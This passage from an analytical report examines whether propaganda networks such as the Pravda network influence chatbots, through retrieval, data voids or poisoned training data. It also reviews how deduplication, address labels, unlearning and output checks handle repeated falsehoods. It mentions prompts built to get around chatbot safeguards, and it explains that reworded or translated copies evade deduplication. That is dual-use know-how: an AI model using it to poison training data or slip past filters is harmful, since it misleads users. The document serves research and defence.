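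There is better evidence that some propagandists want to influence AI, though this doesn't show that they have succeeded. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces pro-Kremlin material in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has republished some of Dougan's stories, but VIGINUM traced its administration to a company in Crimea.

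### The NewsGuard audit

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tried to measure the effect. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

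Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. One prompt asked why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned the app, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

The 33.55% figure combines all three kinds of prompt, so it doesn't estimate how often someone asking a neutral question would see misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim but urged caution. Because the network copies its material, a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found the claim on another site. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked directly to a false story on a Pravda site.

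NewsGuard described the network's 3.6 million articles as "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots in the audit cited only 92 of them.

At least some of the answers must have come from retrieval. When asked whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. The audit appeared in March, too soon for the article to have reached the chatbot through training. NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating "retrieved data" but also explained the danger as the saturation of training data, and its test did not separate the effects of retrieval from those of training.

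### The data-void account

A data void is a subject with so few reliable pages that searches return mostly unreliable ones. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that data voids explain chatbots' references to the Pravda network better than successful grooming does.

The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025, a few weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. Five of their 13 prompts came from that audit. Three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, with names or places too specific for anyone to have debunked the stories. The researchers entered each prompt in four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

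Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports", which could still make the story look respectable.

Of the 34 references, 20 came from the obscure prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts, and none from the prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced references across all kinds of prompt, so they read this pattern as evidence for data voids.

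That inference is weaker than it looks, because both accounts predict more trouble with obscure claims. Flooding, too, should work best where there is little other text on the topic. The obscure prompts also closely resembled the Pravda stories, and a search engine might rank a page highly for matching the question even when better pages exist.

Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Copilot gave almost all the answers that referred to Pravda sites, while Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 that supported a false claim. Most of the false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. They could have come from other web pages or from training, or the models could have made them up. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out this last possibility.

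The 416 answers are also less informative than 416 independent answers would be. Three of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt eight times added little. The comparison between kinds of prompt is based on just 13 examples. The study is good evidence that people who ask about well-known claims rarely see Pravda links, but much weaker evidence about why the links appear when they do.

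Both explanations can be true at once. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how repeating specific terms across fringe sites can exploit a data void. Inventing an event, a person or a product also creates the void, as the bixonimania hoax did. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a commercial example from 2026. Paid services published promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

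### Search on and search off

To find out whether a flood has changed a model's weights, researchers would need to ask the same questions of a model trained before the flood and one trained after it, each with web search on and off.

Suppose the older model repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers without search and 30% with search. If the newer model's figures are 6% and 30%, the pages mislead the chatbot when it retrieves them, but training on them has had almost no effect. If the newer model repeats the claim in 25% of its answers without search, it has probably learned the claim from its training data.

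Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the test would also need control claims, meaning similar falsehoods that the network never published. If the newer model were also more likely than the older one to repeat those, the network would be a poor explanation for the change. With an open model whose training data is published, researchers could check how many of the network's pages it was trained on.

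None of the audits described here made this comparison. A small test in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report from the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index, came closest by changing what search could return. Researchers gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites that they attributed to hostile states. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the result suggests that blocking known sites may not remove a claim that other sites have copied.

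### Ordinary Russian state media

Later audits found many Russian sources in chatbots' answers but very few links to the Pravda network. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites.

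The wording of the question again affected how often the chatbots cited such sources. They did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to prompts that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Differences between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian were small.

AI answers in Russian include sources owned or influenced by hostile states much more often than answers in other languages tested. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews about that year's parliamentary election in Latvia. It found such sources in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. In a similar test on the Swedish election, the figure for Russian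 answers was 20.9%.

The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile-state citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such. The answers were generally factual, so the 34.6% measures exposure to sources, not the rate of false statements.

The share of answers with such sources did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that how assistants choose sources explains the language gap better than a coordinated campaign does. The flat trend is evidence against a late surge aimed at voters, but it cannot exclude a constant effect from a network that publishes at a steady rate all year.

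Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which fits poorly with the data-void account. A topic can be well documented in Latvian and still have few independent pages in Russian, so a void might exist in one language but not another. But the study suggests that assistants also use state media when other sources are available.

In a smaller test, Samokhodskyi (*The AI lens of cognitive warfare*) asked six models seven questions about Russian propaganda claims and likewise found that the language affected how likely an answer was to contain disinformation. Retrieval can therefore produce a language gap much like the one that state media in training data may cause. Auditing a chatbot with web search cannot show which of the two caused a gap.

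### Questions chosen for being obscure

The Global Disinformation Index reports much higher rates of repetition because it tested for repetition where it was most likely. Its researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. When asked about contested or false claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral did so in 71%.

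Claude and Mistral sometimes repeated a claim without endorsing it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers on contested claims. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. These figures cover how the models handle data voids and do not measure how often ordinary users receive false answers. Without a comparison group of well-covered topics, they also cannot show how much difference the void made.

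One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. In one answer, Mistral said yes without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral the same question eight times, its answers ranged from an unqualified yes to a statement that it had found no evidence for the claim. The weights were the same each time, so a single answer is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

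GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so audits that count only links can miss some of the sources used for an answer.

Very few pages may be enough to produce such answers. Demos, a British think tank, selected 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under US and EU sanctions that presents itself as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers questioned five models about these claims in English, French and German. The models rejected or debunked the claim in 52% of answers, while 16.6% of answers repeated or endorsed the organisation's material in a way that could serve propaganda. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

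Other sites had also spread some of the claims, so ten articles is not a full count of the repetition. Still, one relevant page in the search results is enough to expose a chatbot to a claim. OpenAI replied that the study had used a since-retired model that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. Nobody counted these answers. The figure is the product of several estimates:

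answers per month = people who use chatbots for news × share of interest in Ukraine × prompts per visit × 0.18

The calculation takes the number of people from a survey of news habits and each country's population. It assumes that each person visits a chatbot for news once a month, which is probably too low. The share of interest in Ukraine comes from Google Trends, which measures Google searches, not questions to chatbots. The number of prompts per visit comes from a separate study and is an average for all subjects.

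These steps are cautious. The organisation's figures for Germany imply that about 4% of Germans use chatbots for news and that each of them asks about Ukraine roughly once every five months. If more people use chatbots for news, or if they ask about Ukraine more often, the total is higher.

The last step, however, probably makes the estimate too high. The 0.18 is the share of answers in the ISD investigation that cited a Russian state-attributed source, and two-thirds of the prompts were biased or malicious. Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. At the 11% rate for neutral questions, about 308,000 of them would cite such a source. Only two in 300 answers linked to the Pravda network, and counting only those links would bring the total under 19,000.

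"Influenced" is also a strong word for what ISD measured, which was whether answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. That measure would include an answer that quotes a Russian ministry to dispute its claim, but miss one that repeats a Russian falsehood without a link. The American Sunlight Project calls its result a conservative baseline, but it lists only limitations that make the estimate too low and does not discuss the mix of prompts behind the 18%. Half a million is a plausible order of magnitude for answers that cite Russian state-attributed sources, but not an estimate of how many answers LLM grooming has changed. Maristany de las Casas states that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

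### Repetition inside a prompt

When a search returns five pages with the same claim, the claim appears five times in the model's input. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (September 2026) tested whether such repetition makes a claim seem truer to a model, but with social media posts instead of search results.

Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in every feed. With the feeds still in its context, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated truth, importance, interest and sentiment in separate runs. If repetition raised all four ratings alike, the model would be responding to familiarity in general rather than judging the claim truer in particular. The researchers used 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings.

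The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma's truth ratings for repeated statements rose more than its other ratings, as the human illusory truth effect would predict. Qwen's truth ratings rose by about as much, but its importance ratings rose even more, so general familiarity explains its results better. Llama rated repeated statements very slightly higher on truth but lower on everything else. GPT-5-nano showed no detectable change in truth ratings and rated repeated statements less interesting.

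The study compared a statement the model had seen five times with statements it had never seen, so it cannot establish whether five appearances have more effect than one, which is what matters for a flood of similar pages. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves did. All four models were small, and larger ones may respond differently.

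Whatever the effect, it ends with the conversation.

### How long a retrieved falsehood lasts

An audit of a chatbot with search tests the model and the search index together, as they were at the time. A retrieved falsehood comes from the index, not from the model's weights, so finding the same errors in a later audit would not show that the model had learned them.

False claims can persist in a search index, though. Yu and colleagues built a simulated web in which AI agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched for and published articles. Some agents promoted one of 540 invented claims. In the most susceptible setting, 96.0% of the other agents came to accept the claims. After the promoters withdrew, acceptance barely declined, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. The models' weights did not change. The simulation was closed and started with no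 pages about the false claim, so the real web, with its fact-checkers and competing sources, might correct such claims faster.

Other websites have already extended the Pravda network's reach by linking to its articles. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside sites that had done so within a year. Researchers reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% treated the Pravda article as credible, while only 3% explained that it came from a Russian-aligned operation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found such links on Wikipedia too. Search engines can count a link as a sign of trust even when the linking page disputes the article, so debunking an article may help it rank higher.

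These secondary pages would remain if every Pravda site closed, and a crawler could collect them for the next model's training data. That model could then learn false claims that current models find through search, but none of these audits tested whether this has happened.

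## Attempts to remove a repeated falsehood, and how it can return

Developers remove repeated text, a process called deduplication, mainly because copies waste computation and make models recite their training data. Researchers have therefore tested deduplication for those effects, not for its effect on false claims. Still, the way deduplication software finds copies suggests which false pages it would miss.

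### How deduplication finds copies

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used two methods that are the basis of current practice. One sorts the whole training text so that identical passages are next to each other, then cuts repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

The second, MinHash, compares whole documents. It breaks each one into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates the Jaccard index of each pair:

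J = runs found in both documents / runs found in at least one of them

Comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long, so the software stores a short signature for each document and examines only pairs whose signatures partly match. With Lee and colleagues' settings, it examines a pair with probability 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, where J is the pair's Jaccard similarity. It then treats the two documents as duplicates if turning one into the other would change less than a fifth of the tokens.

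"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" reports that about 3% of documents in C4, a web dataset, had a near-duplicate, even though its developers had already removed many copies. The figure was almost 14% for a collection of news articles. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared more than 61,000 times in C4.

Lee and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. When the models wrote without a prompt, 1.9% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with less than 0.2% for each model trained on deduplicated text. Deduplication did not worsen general performance. This is strong evidence that deduplication reduces verbatim copying. The researchers did not test whether it changes which of two rival claims a model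 prefers, or whether it makes models worse at recalling facts.

Cutting repeated passages can separate a claim from its source. If forty sites print the same statement under the line "according to the ministry", deduplication software may delete the line from most of them and leave the parts that differ. A model would then learn the content without the attribution.

### One claim, copied and reworded

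Suppose a page states, "Doctors warn that cracking your knuckles every day leads to arthritis in later life." Counted in words instead of tokens, the sentence has ten runs of five. A copy that ends "in later years" shares nine of them. The two versions have eleven different runs between them, so J is 9/11, or 0.82. By the formula, the software has an over 99.9% chance of examining this pair. Only one word in 14 differs, so the software will delete one of the two versions.

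Another page states, "Pop your finger joints often enough and you will end up with arthritis." It makes the same claim as the first page but shares no run of five words with it, so J is zero and the software never examines the pair. Even two pages that shared half their runs would have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being examined. Lowering the threshold would catch more edited copies, but two independently written pages would still share almost no five-word runs. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, reports the same weakness of MinHash in a collection of claims and adds a second pass that compares meanings.

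Near-duplicate removal can also delete a correction. If a newspaper corrects an article by changing "leads to arthritis" to "does not lead to arthritis", the old and new versions are near-duplicates, and the rule for choosing between them determines which one the model is trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes keeping the most recently crawled version. That would favour the corrected article unless the crawler later found an uncorrected copy on another site. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes ranking documents by source and quality.

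A model may also learn the claim better from the restatements that survive than it would have from the deleted copies. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating a text word for word helped only up to about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Paraphrasing prevented the fall, but larger batches weakened its benefit for learning facts. This could explain why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, found a large benefit from varied wording, while Chang and colleagues, who used much larger ones, did not. Since developers usually pretrain with large batches, restatements may have less advantage over copies in practice than in the experiments with invented biographies.

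### Repetition that developers put back

Current open corpora go through much more deduplication than C4 did. Olmo 3's developers started with 38.7 billion web documents that had passed basic filters. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A third step removed repeated passages from the remaining documents, cutting the text by 14%.

The developers then deliberately included some of the remaining documents several times, choosing those that a classifier scored highest for quality. In one example from *Olmo 3*, they discard the bottom 40% of documents on a subject and include the top 5% seven times.

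Dropping low-quality pages and repeating the best ones could help a correction. Suppose 100 different false pages about knuckles and 12 corrections survive deduplication. If all 12 corrections rank in the top 5% for quality and each appears seven times, they make 84 copies. If the false pages are of ordinary quality, 40 are dropped, 55 appear once and five appear seven times, for a total of 90. The false share falls from 89% to 52% without the developers checking any of the claims.

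However, the classifier had learned to recognise text that resembles chatbot answers and posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. A clear, friendly page claiming that knuckle cracking ruins your joints might score very well. If the false pages were as well written as the corrections, the filter would not change the ratio between them. Blocking unreliable sites would miss copies of their text on other sites, as with Chinese state media.

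*FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, uses the number of copies of a document as a guide to its quality. Its developers deleted near-copies but recorded how many each document had. Their quality filters removed an above-average share of the documents that had never been copied and of those that had been copied most. The filters removed the smallest share of documents with an intermediate number of copies, and the developers repeated some of these up to ten times. Models trained on the resulting corpus generally scored higher on benchmarks. If a moderate number of sites had copied a false story, the developers could therefore have deleted the copies and then restored some of them by repeating the document.

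The software also looked for duplicates only within each language. If someone translates the knuckle article into 40 languages, all 40 versions can remain.

### Deduplication by meaning

Developers can find restatements by comparing the meaning of documents. NVIDIA's documentation describes how its software does this. A model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The software groups similar embeddings, measures how close the documents in each group are to one another, and keeps one document from each set of documents that are closer together than a chosen threshold.

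An embedding of a whole page reflects the page's subject at least as much as its position on that subject. A page claiming that knuckle cracking causes arthritis and a page denying it use much the same vocabulary, so software that compares embeddings might treat them as duplicates and delete either one. A strict similarity threshold would avoid this but also miss many restatements of the same claim.

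A language model can distinguish texts about the same fact from texts that are merely similar. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) did this to remove test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question. It used embeddings to find up to ten similar training questions for each test question, then had a 72-billion-parameter language model decide whether each close match asked for exactly the same fact. Questions about different facts of one person's life did not count as duplicates. Doing this for billions of web pages would take far more computation, and most pages make many claims, only some of which appear elsewhere.

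Even software that perfectly identified repeated claims would create a problem if it kept only one page per claim. It would reduce 5,000 false pages and 12 corrections to one of each, which would be a great improvement in that case. But it would also leave one page stating that the Earth is round and one stating that it is flat. Repetition is often a sign that many people have independently confirmed a claim, and ignoring the number of pages removes this evidence along with the effects of copying.

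Reducing every fact to one document would also make true facts harder to learn. Kandpal and colleagues found that models do much worse on facts that few documents cover. Deduplication by meaning therefore works best for thinning out very similar pages, but used that way it would leave many restatements of a popular falsehood in the data.

Restatements may matter more as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German. They calculated the gradient for each version, the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, but in more capable models they were consistently more alike.

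If the same is true of single claims, 40 translations could reinforce a falsehood in a strong model almost as much as 40 copies would, even though deduplication software treats the translations as unrelated. This is an inference, because the study compared gradients for whole documents and did not test which claims the models treated as true.

### Telling the model where text came from

Another approach keeps the false pages but gives the model a way to distinguish them from reliable ones. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, notes that pretraining mixes documents from every kind of source without labels. A model must therefore distinguish sources mainly by their style, which a careful propagandist can imitate.

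*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple remedy, putting each document's web address in front of its text. For the last 10% of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Models trained this way learned more from the same amount of text. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source and did not depend on the meaning of site names.

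Such labels could allow the kind of learned trust that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found with random tags. But the same experiment suggests that labels would not block false information completely. Although the tags gave the model a way to recognize unreliable definitions, it answered slightly worse with those definitions than with none at all, which means that it had still absorbed some of the false information.

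*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that labels also make a model easier to steer, including towards untruthful text. The experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers could not explain why web addresses improved performance.

None of these studies of web addresses tested whether labeling text with its address reduces the effect of a common falsehood. A test would need a corpus in which unreliable sites make a claim far more often than reliable ones deny it, and two models trained on it, one with addresses and one without. The test questions should omit addresses, as ordinary users' questions do. A model might learn that conspiracy sites and medical journals disagree about a disease and still have no instruction about which to follow.

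### Corrections, edits and unlearning

The most direct way to correct a falsehood a model has learned is to finetune it on the correct answer. Varied wording seems to help here too. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a study of how to teach models new facts from limited text, accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases of each fact and began to level off at about three. Replacing a falsehood may take more effort than teaching a new fact, as that study did.

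Correcting one answer can leave related errors in place, as the guessing game with the corrected capitals showed. Tian and Rizoiu varied the figure in the bushfire posts separately from the wording. Models trained on the misleading wording still asserted that people had been arrested for arson, even when every post gave the figure as 24. Training that corrected only the figure could therefore also have left the misleading story intact.

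*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes devoting 5 to 10% of finetuning tokens to false claims that are marked as false and paired with corrections. The pairing matters because Slocum and colleagues found that a warning alone had little effect on plausible claims. But the comparison with vaccines suggests protection against new falsehoods. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to give the treated model new false documents and compare it with an untreated one.

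Model editing is more targeted than training on many examples. It calculates a small change to the weights, often in only a few layers, that replaces one answer with another. This takes little computation and leaves most other answers unchanged, which is a weakness when related answers should change too. For example, a model edited to deny that knuckle cracking causes arthritis should also stop advising people with sore hands to give up the habit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that prominent editing methods often failed to make such related changes consistently.

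Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model without replacing it, for instance by training the model to make the unwanted answer less likely. It is hard to tell whether the knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the other facts, which were not in the retraining data, so most of the information had remained in the weights.

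The retraining in that experiment was designed to bring the facts back, whereas a falsehood would have to survive whatever training a developer did next. In the poisoning experiments, training on clean text about other subjects did not restore the backdoors, but those backdoors had not gone through unlearning. There is little direct evidence on how often a corrected misconception returns after ordinary further training.

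There is somewhat more evidence on whether removed information can return through another language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed selected facts from Persian text and then continued pretraining a model on it. The model could still know those facts from English. When the researchers deleted only the Persian sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. Deleting every Persian mention of the subject came closer to removing the facts. Deleting a similar amount of random text had almost no effect, so the loss was not simply due to having less Persian text.

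Putting the names back in neutral Persian sentences unexpectedly made the answers worse. One suggested explanation is that repeating these bland sentences gave the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of the subject, which displaced what it had learned from English.

These facts were true, but the design does not depend on their truth. A falsehood that a developer filters out of text in one language could therefore return through text in another. To check a correction, a developer would need to ask the model about the claim in several languages and wordings, and test it on tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it.

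### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Developers can also leave the falsehood in the model and try to catch it in the output. Alber and colleagues did this in the medical study that planted misinformation in training data. Their software extracted the medical terms in each passage and the relations between them, such as the claim that a drug treats a disease. It then looked for these relations in a knowledge graph, a database of established links between medical concepts, and flagged passages containing any it could not find.

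The method caught 91.9% of the harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. That rate of false alarms would be tolerable if a clinician reviewed the warnings, but irritating if the software just blocked the answers.

Checking claims against a knowledge graph works regardless of how often the training data repeated them, but it requires a reliable and current database. Experts have spent decades building such databases for medicine, but most historical, political and commercial claims have no equivalent. A graph may also lack a recent discovery and flag it as an error, or contain a belief that researchers have since rejected.

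### Whether a new model starts clean

The state-media audits suggest that a slant can reappear even in a new model trained from scratch, because the old text is still in its training data.

Deleting a page from the web may not remove it from future training data. Olmo 3's web text came from 104 Common Crawl collections and FineWeb2's from 96, the oldest of them from 2013. A page that its owner took down in 2015 can still be in these archives. The invented eye disease and the microscopy phrase could therefore remain available to developers long after every live page about them has been corrected or removed.

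Language models also write some of the new pages on the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated how many by sampling pages from the Internet Archive for each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page, if it had at least 100 words, through a commercial detector that had done well in their own tests. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before the release of ChatGPT.

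The figure covers only new websites and includes text that people wrote with some help from AI. It also doesn't measure the share of machine-written text in any model's training data, since developers also use older pages and discard many new ones. Still, a model trained on a recent web crawl will probably learn from a lot of text written by earlier models.

The researchers also tested whether the web had become less accurate. A language model extracted factual claims from a sample of pages, and 50 people checked them. The share of false claims was not higher in months with more AI text. If anything, it was slightly lower, but the correlation of −0.19 could easily be due to chance.

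This is only partly reassuring. Each checker assessed claims from five pages, for a total of at most 250 pages over 33 months, or seven or eight a month. A sample that small could miss a moderate rise in errors. The test also counted false claims of every kind, so it would not detect a change from thousands of scattered mistakes to one mistake repeated just as many times.

The evidence for a loss of variety is stronger. Pages the detector attributed to AI were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and pages across the web were more similar in months with more AI text.

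### Model collapse and the original data

"Model collapse" is the decline that can occur when each model learns from the output of the previous one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed it in a language model with 125 million parameters. They finetuned the model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, finetuned the next model on that dataset, and so on for several generations. The models became worse at predicting real text and began to produce sequences that the original model would rarely have written. The decline was much smaller when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data.

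Sampling alone can cause such a loss. Suppose a model trained on the 5,012 pages about knuckles writes 500 new ones and gives each version as often as it appeared in its training text. The 12 corrections were 0.24% of the pages, so the probability that none of the new pages contains a correction is

(1 − 12/5,012)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

If the next model trains only on the new pages, there is a 30% chance that its training data will not include the correction, in which case no later model could recover it. A rare falsehood could vanish in the same way, because the risk depends on how rare a version is, not on whether it is true.

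Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this sequence is unrealistic because new text usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they calculated that the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the last, but never exceeded about 1.6 times its initial value when the data accumulated. Small language models trained on simple stories also got worse when new data replaced the old, but not when the data accumulated.

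Judging by the archives, developers' practice is closer to accumulation, so complete collapse seems unlikely as long as they keep the older text. Dolezal and colleagues add that most experiments follow a single line of models, so it is still unclear whether the damage would be the same on a web where many different models write.

### Entrenchment of a single false claim

Keeping the original pages prevents a correction from disappearing, but the correction can still become a smaller share of the total. Suppose 60 pages give the false version of a claim and 40 give the correct one. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer then writes 100 new pages, all of them false, which raises the false share from 60% to 80%. If a model trained on all 200 pages writes another 100 in the same way, the false share rises to 87%.

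This is entrenchment, in which an initial majority grows because models repeat it. It differs from the collapse in the earlier experiments because all 40 correct pages are still there. The majority version grows whether it is true or false. If the false version had started with 40 pages instead, its share would have fallen to 20% and then 13%. A chatbot that gave each answer in proportion to its probability would leave the average share unchanged.

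Real chatbots are less predictable than this example. Many have been trained to reject famous misconceptions, so the text they write about knuckles may well add corrections to the web. Obscure claims are a greater worry because developers are less likely to have corrected them and few other pages contradict them.

Deduplication would probably not stop chatbots from reintroducing a falsehood, because they can word the same claim differently each time. Kazdan and colleagues compared a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents with ordinary web text and found that close matches in meaning began to multiply unusually fast at about a tenth of the corpus size. However, they used embeddings to measure similarity between documents, not to count how often one claim appeared.

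No experiment seems to have measured entrenchment directly. Studies of model collapse track prediction errors and variety, and Yu and colleagues never retrained the models in their simulated web. Dolezal and colleagues leave the effect of recursive training on accuracy to future research. Researchers could test for entrenchment by planting a false claim and its correction at a known ratio, training each model partly on text from the previous one, and measuring how often each generation repeats the false claim. They would need to compare models with and without post-training, since that may decide whether machine-written pages repeat the error or correct it.
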